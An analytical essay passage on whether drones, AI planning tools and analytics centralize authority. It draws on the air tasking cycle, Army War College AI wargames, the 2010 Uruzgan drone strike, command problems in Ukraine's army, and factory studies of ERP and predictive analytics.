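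Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a system that moves information quickly may lead commanders to underestimate how many people, and how much time, good judgment still requires. Staff may also stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper on the use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. He insists that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but this concerns only formal authority.

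The published accounts of the XVIII Airborne Corps's experiments emphasize speed and staff numbers, just as RAND's studies emphasized performance. A better test of centralization would be fairly easy with Maven, because it sends fire orders only after someone approves them. The Army could record each approver's rank and headquarters before and after a unit received the system. It could also record how often approvers changed the proposed target, as a rough measure of their real authority.

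### The 72-hour air plan

Air operations are the clearest example of central planning that AI could change. The main American process, the joint air tasking cycle, takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. It produces the air tasking order, which sets where every aircraft goes, when it refuels and which radio frequencies it uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine how AI could speed up each stage, but the system they propose does not yet exist.

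| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Result | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Commander's priorities | Outside their proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Ranked list of targets | Keep one current list for all headquarters |
| Weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Plan matching aircraft to targets | Draft the schedule in minutes for people to review |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order | Write most of it automatically |

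The cycle dates from the Vietnam War. It is slow because one change can affect many flights. Adding a target may require taking an aircraft from another mission, and the replacement for that aircraft may need a different tanker. Planners therefore lock the target list 36 hours before flying starts. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets, but not enough to handle dozens of changes. In 2003, General Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become important, according to a firsthand account in the report.

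Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the scheduling problem to the one FedEx and Amazon solve daily. Allocating aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, and they estimate that software could cut this to a few hours, including human review. They do not expect software to reliably choose weapons and plan individual missions, which still takes experienced people. Planners at the air operations center currently match targets to units and delegate detailed mission planning to those units.

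A faster cycle can benefit either headquarters or the squadrons, depending on who gets the time it saves. Planners now have 24 hours between locking the target list and issuing the order. If software cut that to 6, headquarters could lock the list 18 hours before flying instead of 36, so the senior commander could change priorities much later. Or headquarters could still lock the list at 36 hours and issue the order 30 hours before flying instead of 12, giving squadrons far longer to plan their missions. Franks would presumably have preferred the later lock, while a squadron commander might prefer the earlier order.

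The same software could also give subordinate headquarters more say in the plan. If a subordinate headquarters could see all the available aircraft and tankers, it could work out the effects of swapping two missions and propose the change itself. If it lost contact with the air operations center, it could draft an order for its own area, as the Air Force's idea of distributed control requires. But aircraft would remain scarce, which is the Air Force's main reason for having one commander set priorities. Someone would still have to decide which unit goes without a tanker, even if software can show how moving it would affect other missions.

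Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identify data as the biggest obstacle to using this software. Much of what it needs is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. Their report's first recommendation is to overcome the bureaucratic resistance and make those data available. Sharing the data could prevent dangerous mistakes, because a planner with an out-of-date list may bomb a target that has since been moved to the no-strike list. But it would also transfer local knowledge to headquarters, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect to favor centralization. Once headquarters knows which crews are rested and which bombs are ready, it no longer has to ask the squadron what the squadron can do.

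Their second example, ammunition supply, raises the same issue. Artillery units now report their ammunition stocks and expected needs, often incompletely or inaccurately. Software could combine live stock data with planned attacks and keep an ammunition order ready for "the appropriate commander" to send. This saves work if that commander is in the battery, but a commander at corps headquarters could order less ammunition for a battery than it would have requested, because the corps's plan did not account for what the battery expects.

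### "The machine said it was okay"

Staff can also give up control to the software. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran the language model GPT-4o.

In a wargame set in the Pacific on July 18, the organizers discouraged a team of staff officers from using AI at the start, because earlier games had shown problems with relying on it too soon. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan, an AI system, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players realized after thirty minutes. One of them still defended it because "the machine said it was okay." The team changed the plan so late that it nearly lost the game.

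In the other exercise, on July 1, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt its advice. But neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the AI's instructions and source material did not mention. The instructor noticed the omission. The AI's influence was weaker here, since the students might have overlooked Taiwan without it.

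Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They observed how players used AI but did not measure how commanders and subordinates divided authority. They fear that AI will weaken mission command by replacing the judgment that people are supposed to exercise themselves. In the Pacific game, the team kept its formal right to choose a plan but started from a proposal that none of its members had worked out. If a theater headquarters and its subordinate units all started from the same software's proposal, each might appear to be deciding for itself.

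They also argue that language models cannot reason about unprecedented situations, because the models depend on patterns in past data. That conclusion is much too broad to draw from two exercises with GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind those available in late 2026. The players' deference is the more lasting concern. A better model would have been less likely to forget the resource limits, but officers who had seen it succeed many times would also have had less reason to check its work.

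Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think through a problem before asking AI about it, and that training push models until they fail. They also want staff to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand their plan well enough to explain it. That last rule would be hard to follow in a headquarters that had cut its staff from 2,000 to 20, because the remaining officers might not have time to do the work without AI.

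## What live drone video has done to command

The electronic map that misled General Franks showed him where his units were but not what was happening to them. Live drone video shows a superior what a subordinate is facing as it happens, so he can see a man run into a building and say what to do about it before the man comes out. Video also gives a general something to ask about every few seconds, whereas a map might do so once an hour.

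In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the analyst Roger McDermott points out that a brigade commander with live drone imagery can watch events that only a battalion, company or platoon commander would once have seen. He warns of an "illusion of control." Neither a digital map nor an overhead camera can show the brigade commander whether a company's leader has slept in the past two days, or whether the soldiers trust their newest replacements.

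Video also shows less of the surrounding area than a map does. A drone's camera covers a small patch of ground, so someone who watches only the video can lose track of where that patch is and which way the people in it are going.

### Who can stop an American strike

In Afghanistan in 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator who ran the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator who handled text messages. Analysts known as screeners watched the same video from another base and sent the crew their observations by text chat. An air controller, usually a sergeant, traveled with the ground troops and spoke to the aircraft by radio.

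When troops asked for a strike to protect themselves, the ground force commander, who might be a captain in a small operation, made the decision. He had to judge whether the people on the screen were a legitimate target, then have the controller clear the aircraft to attack. A strike on a listed "high-value individual" needed clearance through the air operations center in Qatar. Special Forces teams under fire from a residential compound had also asked their battalion commander for permission, and he had sometimes refused. Military lawyers at the higher headquarters gave advice when someone called them.

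The table shows this chain on the night of the Uruzgan strike, in which American helicopters attacked a civilian convoy near the village of Khod.

| Who | Where | What they had to go on | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain in command | Khod | Radio reports, intercepted Taliban messages | Order the strike or call it off |
| Air controller | Khod | Radio contact with the aircraft | Clear the aircraft to attack on the captain's order |
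| Predator crew | Nevada | Live video | Describe the scene, fire if cleared |
| Screeners | Florida | The same video | Send text messages to the crew and to Kandahar |
| Battalion headquarters | Kandahar | The same video, text chat, the captain's reports | Stop the strike |
| Higher headquarters | Bagram | The same video | Direct Kandahar |

The captain had the right to decide but could not see the vehicles. Four other groups could see them on video, but none had direct access to his radio intercepts.

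The time available to stop a strike can also be very short. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes an ambush of a Marine patrol in Helmand province in April 2011. Marines at a base 12 miles away watched the drone's video and authorized a missile 29 minutes after the shooting began. An analyst in Indiana had noticed that the three figures on the screen were firing away from the patrol. He sent a message to California, where a trainee doubted it, asked him to check again and did not tell the drone crew. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic, from which he would have learned that a strike was coming. The figures were Americans, and the missile killed two of them.

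The battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures so that analysts' comments would not delay strikes. The analysts said they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. The Pentagon's investigator put much of the blame on the patrol's lieutenant, who had lost track of some of his men and could have called off the strike before the missile was fired. But the lieutenant had not asked for that target. He told investigators that the enemy fire had mostly died down and that he felt he had the situation under control.

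### The Uruzgan strike

In *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020), the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the Uruzgan strike from the official investigation's file. In the early hours of February 21, 2010, helicopters landed a 12-man U.S. Special Forces team and 50 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod to search for a bomb factory. They had orders to wait for daylight, and while they waited they overheard Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather.

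Just before 5 a.m., an American gunship found three vehicles five or six kilometers away, heading roughly toward the village. Its sensors showed only warm shapes in the back. The air controller immediately replied, "those vehicles are bad." The gunship soon ran low on fuel and left the Predator to follow them.

The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes how the Predator crew interpreted one ambiguous sight after another as hostile. When the screeners reported one child beside a vehicle, and then two, the crew objected, and the pilot passed the report on as two "possible" children. The crew then saw what looked like a scuffle, and the pilot told the controller that the passengers might be using human shields. When the travelers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

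At about 7 a.m., after two American jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The screeners wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving and was too far from the Americans to be flanking them. The crew's coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the screeners' view to the troops in Khod.

In Kandahar, one of the three large screens in the battalion's operations center showed the Predator's video. The captain on night duty, who had been in the job for three weeks, watched it from time to time, acknowledged reports and woke no one. The officer who relieved him at 7:35 knew more about such operations and fetched the headquarters' lawyer. The lawyer asked how far the vehicles were from the team, learned they were 12.8 kilometers away, and advised that the grounds for a strike were insufficient. The battalion's officers decided to send other helicopters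 to stop the convoy and search it.

Meanwhile Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the higher headquarters at Bagram, had walked into his operations center and asked, "Have we dropped?" He believed from the video that the convoy was closing in on Khod. At 8:20 he telephoned Kandahar. He gave no direct order, but the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, understood that he wanted a strike. Investigators later showed Benton an icon in the corner of the video indicating that the vehicles were heading southwest. He said he had missed it and admitted that he had never looked at a map.

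The captain in Khod knew about neither discussion. He had heard more radio messages about fighters gathering, and his outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. He concluded that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement, and he ordered two Kiowa helicopters to destroy it. He told investigators that he had informed Kandahar beforehand, but they could not check this because their transcripts of his reports stopped at 6:50. The duty officer in Kandahar insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

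The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly colored clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). By then the convoy was about 15 kilometers from Khod, nearly three times as far as when the gunship found it. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

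The investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless. It also blamed the command posts for failing to give the captain the analysis he needed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. In mid-March he moved to bring most special operations troops there under his direct control, although Stars and Stripes could not determine whether the strike was the reason.

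### Why more viewers did not help

The Uruzgan decision was formally decentralized, since a captain made it while a colonel and a lieutenant colonel were still discussing what to do. But much of the real authority lay with the crew in Nevada, because the captain had to rely on its description of the convoy. He was in Khod, not where the vehicles were, so he depended on a distant camera to see them as much as Benton did.

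Closer control from above could have helped or hurt. If Kandahar had taken over the decision, the passengers would probably have been searched and survived, whereas Bagram might have ordered the strike sooner. Both headquarters had the same video, but the officers in Kandahar also had a measured distance and a lawyer. McHale's criticism of the command posts fits Lamb's finding that too little oversight has done more harm than too much. But to help here, the oversight had to include someone who checked the video against a map.

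Adding viewers could not improve the image. As the convoy grew, the unit in Florida doubled the number of people at every position, but they all watched the same narrow, low-resolution video. The screeners were right about the children and the change of direction, but they too wrongly reported that there were no women in the vehicles.

The screeners' doubts also had to pass through people who disagreed with them. A message from Florida went to the coordinator in Nevada, then to the pilot, then to the controller and finally to the captain. If each of the three people in between passes on 80 percent of the doubts that reach him, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) get to the captain, and hiring more screeners doesn't change that fraction. In Uruzgan the crew readily passed on reports of weapons and resisted reports of children, so the losses were not random. The screeners couldn't correct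 this because they couldn't hear what the pilot was telling the troops.

The captain's messages also changed on the way. He had asked for aircraft in case a fight began. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, the log recorded troops already in contact with the enemy, and the pilots took off believing the team was about to be overrun.

Headquarters in Kandahar could watch the convoy continuously but could not easily speak to the captain. His team probably kept its satellite radio off to save the batteries. To reach him, headquarters would have had to text the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would tell the captain to switch on a satellite phone. McHale called the night officer's behavior "a pretty passive kind of watching." Live video can make officers feel they are taking part in an operation when they have contributed nothing to it.

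It is harder to say how often live video prevents mistakes, because a strike that kills civilians leads to an investigation with hundreds of pages of testimony, while one that a lawyer stops may leave only a line in a log. Still, many participants shared an error again after Uruzgan, in an American strike in Kabul that killed 10 civilians. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) draws on interviews with 22 people directly involved.

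### Command posts in Russia and Ukraine

In Uruzgan one Predator supplied video to everyone. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies fly large numbers of cheap drones along the whole front, and a command post can watch small groups of its own soldiers as well as the enemy.

The clearest description of a headquarters using live drone video to direct soldiers is in Watling (2025), *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Watling reviewed footage of Russian infantry infiltrating Ukrainian lines in groups of two to five. Each soldier wears a radio around his neck, and a command post tracks the group by drone and guides it to a hiding place. The people watching the screen choose the route, a decision a sergeant would once have made.

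Live video lets Russian officers guide soldiers closely, and the soldiers' poor training gives officers a reason to do so. Watling finds that Russia undertrains its infantry and shows little regard for their lives, so few soldiers survive long enough to gain experience. Garicano's model would explain the lack of training as a result of the fast link, but officers may instead guide soldiers closely because they were already untrained. Either way, the soldiers would be in trouble without the link, and that risk became real when Russian forces lost access to Starlink satellite internet in February 2026.

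Ukrainian brigades use live video somewhat differently. Rob Lee, a researcher who regularly visits them, described their situation in spring 2026 on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. Infantry spend at least three months, and often six, in basements or holes dug under trees, with the next position perhaps a kilometer away. Drones do almost all of the observing and most of the killing. Brigade commanders often tell their infantry not to shoot unless Russians come within 20 or 30 meters, because firing reveals the position to any drone overhead. A soldier who sees a Russian farther off reports him, and the brigade sends drones to attack.

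Live drone video largely removes the advantage Hayek gave to the man on the spot over a brigade command post. Officers watching the screens can see the field next to a soldier's basement when he cannot. But they still don't know what he knows about his own condition. Lee mentions a study that found soldiers lose much of their effectiveness after 40 days at the front, partly because they stop caring whether they survive. A position that looks intact on video may contain two exhausted men who can no longer defend it.

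### Orders for a single squad

Ukrainian officers have complained repeatedly that their superiors make decisions that belong several levels lower. The most specific complaint appeared on June 2, 2025, in *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025). The article quotes a source in the defense forces who said that the General Staff was sending out coordinates for individual squad positions. The source said that placing a squad is a job for a platoon commander at most, and that the orders threatened criminal liability for anyone who put it elsewhere. The source also accused General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, of personally writing orders to recapture squad-sized positions.

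The source is anonymous, and the article does not give a rank or mention video. A general can also dictate coordinates with only a map. Named officers have made other complaints, but these are less specific about small units. Anatolii Kozel, who commanded the 53rd Mechanized Brigade for eight months in 2024, said in the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine’s fate hangs in the balance, ‘Soviet’ command culture damages war* that brigades received daily orders to advance and to retake whatever they had lost. CEPA reported that Major Oleksandr Shyrshyn of the 47th Mechanized Brigade publicly criticized the "stupid missions" given to his unit in May 2025. An unnamed commander also told CEPA that he had to justify extra artillery rounds with extensive paperwork.

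This testimony is good evidence that many officers feel over-controlled, but weaker evidence of how common orders to squads are, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. None of these officers described a superior watching a live feed and then directing a platoon over the radio, so their accounts don't directly test the effect of video.

Ukraine's command structure also makes constant intervention from the top harder than it might seem. Until 2025, temporary headquarters stood between the General Staff and the brigades, and ChinaTalk reports that one of them might control 20 brigades. The corps that replaced them control about five each. A headquarters with 20 brigades resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, so it should have had to leave many decisions to its subordinates. The new corps could support their brigades better, but their commanders also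 have four times as much attention for each one and could use it to intervene more.

### Drones that belong to small units

A Predator was expensive and scarce, so senior officers decided where it flew. Small drones have given units much lower in the chain of command their own reconnaissance and weapons. Watling finds precision weapons at every level of both armies. A platoon that once had to ask a higher headquarters for artillery may be able to find and hit a vehicle with drones from its own battalion. Lee describes the Hornet, an attack drone that costs less than $5,000 and uses AI to mark possible targets on the operator's screen, though with some false alarms. He has suggested that the U.S. Marine Corps give Hornets to battalions and a smaller model, the Bumblebee, to companies.

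Small units have also used this equipment to develop their own methods. Watling studied a group of unusually successful Ukrainian units whose commanders were working out how to resume battalion-level attacks. Their operations typically had about seven phases over five to ten days. The plan was not official doctrine, and officers described it in different terms, which suggests that nobody at the top had dictated it. Lee also says Ukrainian units have a lot of room to experiment.

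A unit that has drones does not always get to decide how to use them. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have teams along the whole front that report to their own headquarters, and some assault regiments report directly to Syrskyi. A corps commander may therefore have drones and infantry in his area that he does not control. Even a company's own drone may stream its video to brigade headquarters, where a colonel can use it to overrule the lieutenant who is using it to find a target. The spread of cheap drones is strong evidence that small units can do more without help, but weaker evidence that their superiors allow them to act independently.

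### Soviet habits without drones

Ukrainian officers mostly blame their problems on *radianshchyna*, or Soviet-style culture, and not on technology. They describe a cycle of fear and false reports. A commander who loses a position conceals the loss because he expects that, if he admits it, he will be ordered to retake the position, perhaps with too few men. Headquarters then sends orders based on positions and soldiers it no longer has.

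The Kyiv Independent interviewed nine commanders in early 2025, and commanders at several levels described this cycle. Dmytro Polishchuk, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, said that Russians cut off his soldiers near Ocheretyne in April 2024 after a neighboring unit hid its retreat. Lieutenant Colonel Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov Brigade, reported a destroyed position in mid-2024 and was asked to submit the report later because his superior's sector had already lost 25 positions, the next sector had lost only 20, and the superior feared the comparison. A company commander with the call sign Veter said that after he objected to sending unfit veterans to the front, his battalion commander sent him away for two months of training.

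Ukraine's General Staff denied part of this. It told the Kyiv Independent that commanders are not punished or investigated simply for losing positions, that investigations concern officers who conceal a loss, and that senior command encourages transparency. It did not address the charge that headquarters decides where squads go. Officers may also still be afraid to report losses, because one who believes he will lose his job for being honest will hide them whatever the official policy is.

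A culture like this could produce micromanagement without drones, because a general who knows that his subordinates lie has a reason to give them detailed orders and threaten them with prosecution. In McDermott's account of the First World War, the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin was reprimanded in 1915 for not carrying out an order that had arrived hours too late. That army had field telephones but no drones, and it was not yet Soviet. About 18 months into the full-scale invasion, CEPA described radio messages in which Russian commanders mixed instructions with threats and curses.

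But Soviet training can't be the whole explanation either, because Benton and Singer's tactical generals were Americans, and they intervened several levels down the chain of command once they had a live picture. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, told the Kyiv Independent that a Western brigade commander could also receive an order he thought impossible, and would have to do his best to carry it out if his superior insisted.

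Live drone video is one of several possible causes of increased micromanagement in Ukraine's army, and the timing does not show which were responsible. According to CEPA, junior Ukrainian commanders acted on their own initiative in the Kharkiv counteroffensive of 2022, and complaints about Soviet habits grew after the front stabilized. Ukraine greatly expanded its drone force in 2024. But during the war its army also grew several times larger and brought many officers out of retirement, some of them with Soviet training. A static front also gives headquarters more time to worry about single positions.

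The false reports are evidence against the strong claim that video now lets headquarters see everything. In 2024, when drones were already everywhere, official reports still listed positions that had been lost. Live video can expose a lie only if someone with authority sees the footage and wants to know the truth. Some feeds may never have reached the officers who needed them, and in Krotevych's case the superior knew the truth and wanted to hide it from the next level up.

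The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Fear and false reports make a general want to see for himself, and drones let him do so. A general who trusts his subordinates may watch the same feed and say nothing, or use it to send them help. The Azov Brigade gives some support for this. It fought the same war under the same General Staff, but Krotevych said that its leaders did not pass impossible orders down to the battalions.

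That is one officer's account of his own unit, and Azov differs from ordinary brigades in more than command style. Lee reports that the elite corps, including the one built around Azov, have better-developed staffs. Watling, Lee and the Ukrainian journalists offer no controlled comparison of brigades with similar drones but different command styles.

Bad weather could provide a better test, because it grounds drones without changing anyone's training or fear of punishment. A researcher with access to a brigade's orders could compare how many told a platoon or squad exactly where to go on days when drones flew and on days when they didn't. If such orders were much rarer when drones were grounded, live video would be an important cause, but if they were just as common, the habit of giving them would not depend on video. The comparison would have to account for Russian troops' preference for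 attacking in bad weather, which gives headquarters more reason to intervene.

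## What analytics and AI have done to authority inside companies

Unlike most of the military evidence, the evidence from companies covers large numbers of similar units whose technology and decision rights researchers can record. One large study of factories found that plant managers had more authority where their firms used planning software, while another found that they had less where their plants used predictive software.

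### Planning software and data networks

Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews from the summer of 2006 with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They scored each manager's autonomy by combining answers about how much the manager could invest without asking headquarters and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The managers also said whether they or their workers set the pace of work and divided up the tasks.

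The technology data came from Harte-Hanks, a company that records which computer systems businesses use and sells the information to suppliers such as IBM. Because this data came from a separate source, a manager who exaggerated his own authority could not also distort the record of his plant's software.

Bloom and colleagues compared three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's records on production, orders, stock, staff and finance in one system that a plant manager can consult. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps workers solve production problems. Intranets are private data networks that link a company's sites.

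| Technology | Plant managers' autonomy | Workers' autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher by 0.19 standard deviations | Not in the main comparison |
| CAD/CAM | Not in the main comparison | Higher |
| Intranet | Lower by 0.19 standard deviations | Lower, but possibly by chance |

If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.19 standard deviations would move a manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. An intranet would move the same manager from the middle down to about the 43rd. In a plant with both technologies, the two effects would roughly cancel. This matters for AI because a forecasting system on a shared network improves both information and communication.

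ERP and intranets had opposite associations with local autonomy, which helps rule out some other explanations. If these technologies mainly made it easier for plants to coordinate with one another, both should have increased autonomy. If they mainly helped headquarters monitor managers whose interests differed from its own, both should have reduced it. Firms with ERP were also somewhat more likely to have an intranet, so a hidden factor such as modern management would have to explain why autonomy was higher with one and lower with the other.

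Still, a headquarters that already wanted control might have bought a network to exercise it. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for differences in network prices that did not depend on how a firm divided authority. Differences in telecommunications regulation made leased data lines much more expensive in some countries, such as Poland, than in others, such as Sweden. But Polish and Swedish firms differ in many other ways, so they tested whether the price mattered more in industries that rely heavily on networks. The invented autonomy scores below illustrate the reasoning.

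| | Country with expensive lines | Country with cheap lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry that relies on networks | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Industry that hardly uses them | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Managers in the first country have more autonomy in both industries, perhaps because of national custom. Custom can explain a difference of 0.2, and the method attributes the other 0.4 to the price of lines. In the real data, expensive lines were associated with fewer intranets and more autonomy for managers in the industries that relied on networks. The method would give the wrong answer if the countries with expensive lines also differed in some other way that particularly affected those industries.

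For ERP, Bloom and colleagues used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, is based. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP. Distance predicted whether a firm used SAP's software but not whether it used a competitor's, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect remote firms being less advanced in general.

Both methods found effects in the same direction as the original estimates, but the new estimates were implausibly large. In one version, ERP raised autonomy by 1.67 standard deviations, almost nine times the simple estimate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their cost measures predict the use of these technologies less well than they would like. When they used both measures together, only the ERP result remained statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. The study is therefore better evidence of the direction of these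 effects than of their size.

### Predictive analytics in American factories

Predictive analytics software uses past data to estimate, for example, how much customers will order or how many parts will be defective. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) examined its use in more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants, using confidential census data from 2010 and 2015. Plants that used more predictive analytics delegated fewer decisions to their managers and spent less on managers' pay. Headquarters also had more control over which data these plants gathered.

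*Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from the University of North Carolina's Kenan Institute, describes how predictive analytics let headquarters take over decisions from plant managers. Once headquarters could forecast demand for a plant's products, it no longer needed the plant manager's expertise to set prices and advertising. It could also take over hiring, promotion and pay if it could predict how many workers the plant would need. Labro says the data replaced "the private informational advantage of the plant manager." This is the process Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, at a much earlier stage of the technology.

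When headquarters took decisions away from plant managers, bonuses, promotions and firings became more closely tied to measured performance. Managers were therefore more accountable for results that they had less power to influence. The researchers had expected headquarters to rely less on performance pay, since results would depend less on what the managers did. The tie probably became closer because analytics made targets more accurate, so a missed target was better evidence of poor management.

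Analytics also changed the work of people below the managers. Plants used more part-time and temporary staff, who often had irregular hours and moved between tasks. The total number of workers did not fall noticeably. So the decisions that plant managers lost did not generally pass to workers on the factory floor.

It is less certain that analytics caused the centralization. Use of analytics was highest in younger plants, professionally managed firms and stable industries, and lower in family-owned firms. Some of the firms that used it most may have been centralizing anyway. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that the results held up in a test based on increased government demand for data. A plant that has to collect data for the government has a reason to adopt analytics other than headquarters'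 wish for control. But government demands could also lead headquarters to supervise a plant more closely, with or without the software, so the test does not establish that analytics was the cause.

### Why the factory studies disagree

Differences in measurement probably explain little of the disagreement, because both studies covered investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and relied on reports from inside the firm.

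The technology is a better explanation. In 2006, plant managers mostly used ERP to see what was happening in the company, and they still had to work out what to do about it. A forecast does some of that work, and someone at headquarters can read it as easily as a plant manager can. By the 2010s, cheap sensors and connected machines had also made it much easier to send data from the factory floor. Predictive analytics may therefore have combined the effects of an ERP system and an intranet.

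That combination alone would not explain Labro and colleagues' result, since the two effects in Bloom and colleagues' data roughly cancel out. Control over data may account for the rest. When headquarters decides what a plant records, it is likely to choose data that help it answer its own questions. Theories based on conflicts of interest would also predict Labro and colleagues' result.

The studies also differ in the periods and countries they cover and the comparisons they make. Bloom and colleagues observed authority only once, so they could compare firms with and without a technology but not see what changed after a firm adopted it. Labro and colleagues had data from two years, which makes it easier to separate the spread of analytics from permanent differences between plants.

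Analytics doesn't always go with centralization. More recently, Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found that Swiss organizations that used data analysis to manage their staff left both operational and strategic decisions at lower levels than those that did not. The study adjusts for differences between the two groups by modeling both which organizations adopt analytics and how authority depends on their other characteristics. The estimate is sound if either model is right, but neither can account for unmeasured differences. For instance, an organization that trusts its employees might both delegate more and find it easier to introduce analytics.

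Lehmann concludes that Swiss organizations currently combine analytics with employee empowerment. This fits the view that institutions determine how organizations use technology. But analyzing staff data differs from forecasting factory demand, so the contrast with Labro and colleagues' findings may be due as much to the software as to the country.

### Cookies, groceries and trucks

Some companies set out to centralize. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used live forecasts of customer traffic to run its stores, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount. Through its system, headquarters told managers when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and even when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

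The chain grew to 350 stores with a lean management structure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Fields still made many surprise visits to stores, so she evidently did not rely on the computer alone. In 1993 the company agreed to give its lenders nearly 80 percent of its shares in return for $46 million in loan relief. The Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) attributes the chain's decline to heavy debt and a recession. Neither that decline nor the rapid growth before it is good evidence of whether central control works.

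Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its Retail Link system was automatically generating restocking orders for each store, and managers at headquarters decided which products each store would carry and how many. This is the last stage of the wine order example, in which headquarters places the order itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose both companies as striking early demonstrations, so the two cases show that a chain can centralize these decisions, but not how often chains do.

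Monitoring can change authority inside companies even when it involves no forecasting, as it did in trucking. An employee may take less care of a company truck than an owner-driver takes of his own. On-board computers let companies check how carefully their drivers drove. According to Bloom and colleagues, the economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard (2004) found that these computers led trucking companies to bring more of the work inside the firm, use weaker financial incentives and delegate less.

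Monitoring can also give employees more authority if it measures results instead of conduct. Bloom and colleagues cite Canice Prendergast's argument that a company able to measure results well can pay for them and let the employee decide how to achieve them. The factories Labro and colleagues studied fit only part of this argument, because targets became more accurate and incentives stronger, but managers lost authority. Measuring results better makes delegation safer, but headquarters may still prefer to decide for itself if the same data improve its own decisions.

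### When local managers can overrule the algorithm

A company can also give local managers a recommendation and let them reject it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

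The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for general trends. An early version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. The difference matters because the median worker in these jobs stays only 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

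Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. The managers who made the most exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, these managers should have had the best hires. They also didn't seem to be giving up long service for better work, since the researchers found no gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

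The study did not experimentally remove discretion from some managers. Its data also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would appear to have overruled the test. The result concerns averages, so a manager who makes many bad exceptions may still make a few very good ones, which a ban on exceptions would prevent.

City restaurant inspectors resisted recommendations more openly. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a pilot in which an inspection department gave its inspectors lists of restaurants to visit. Some restaurants came from the top of the inspectors' own rankings. A simple algorithm chose others by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used data from the review site Yelp. The algorithms' choices had over 50 percent more violations than the inspectors'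 choices, and the simple algorithm did nearly as well as the complex one.

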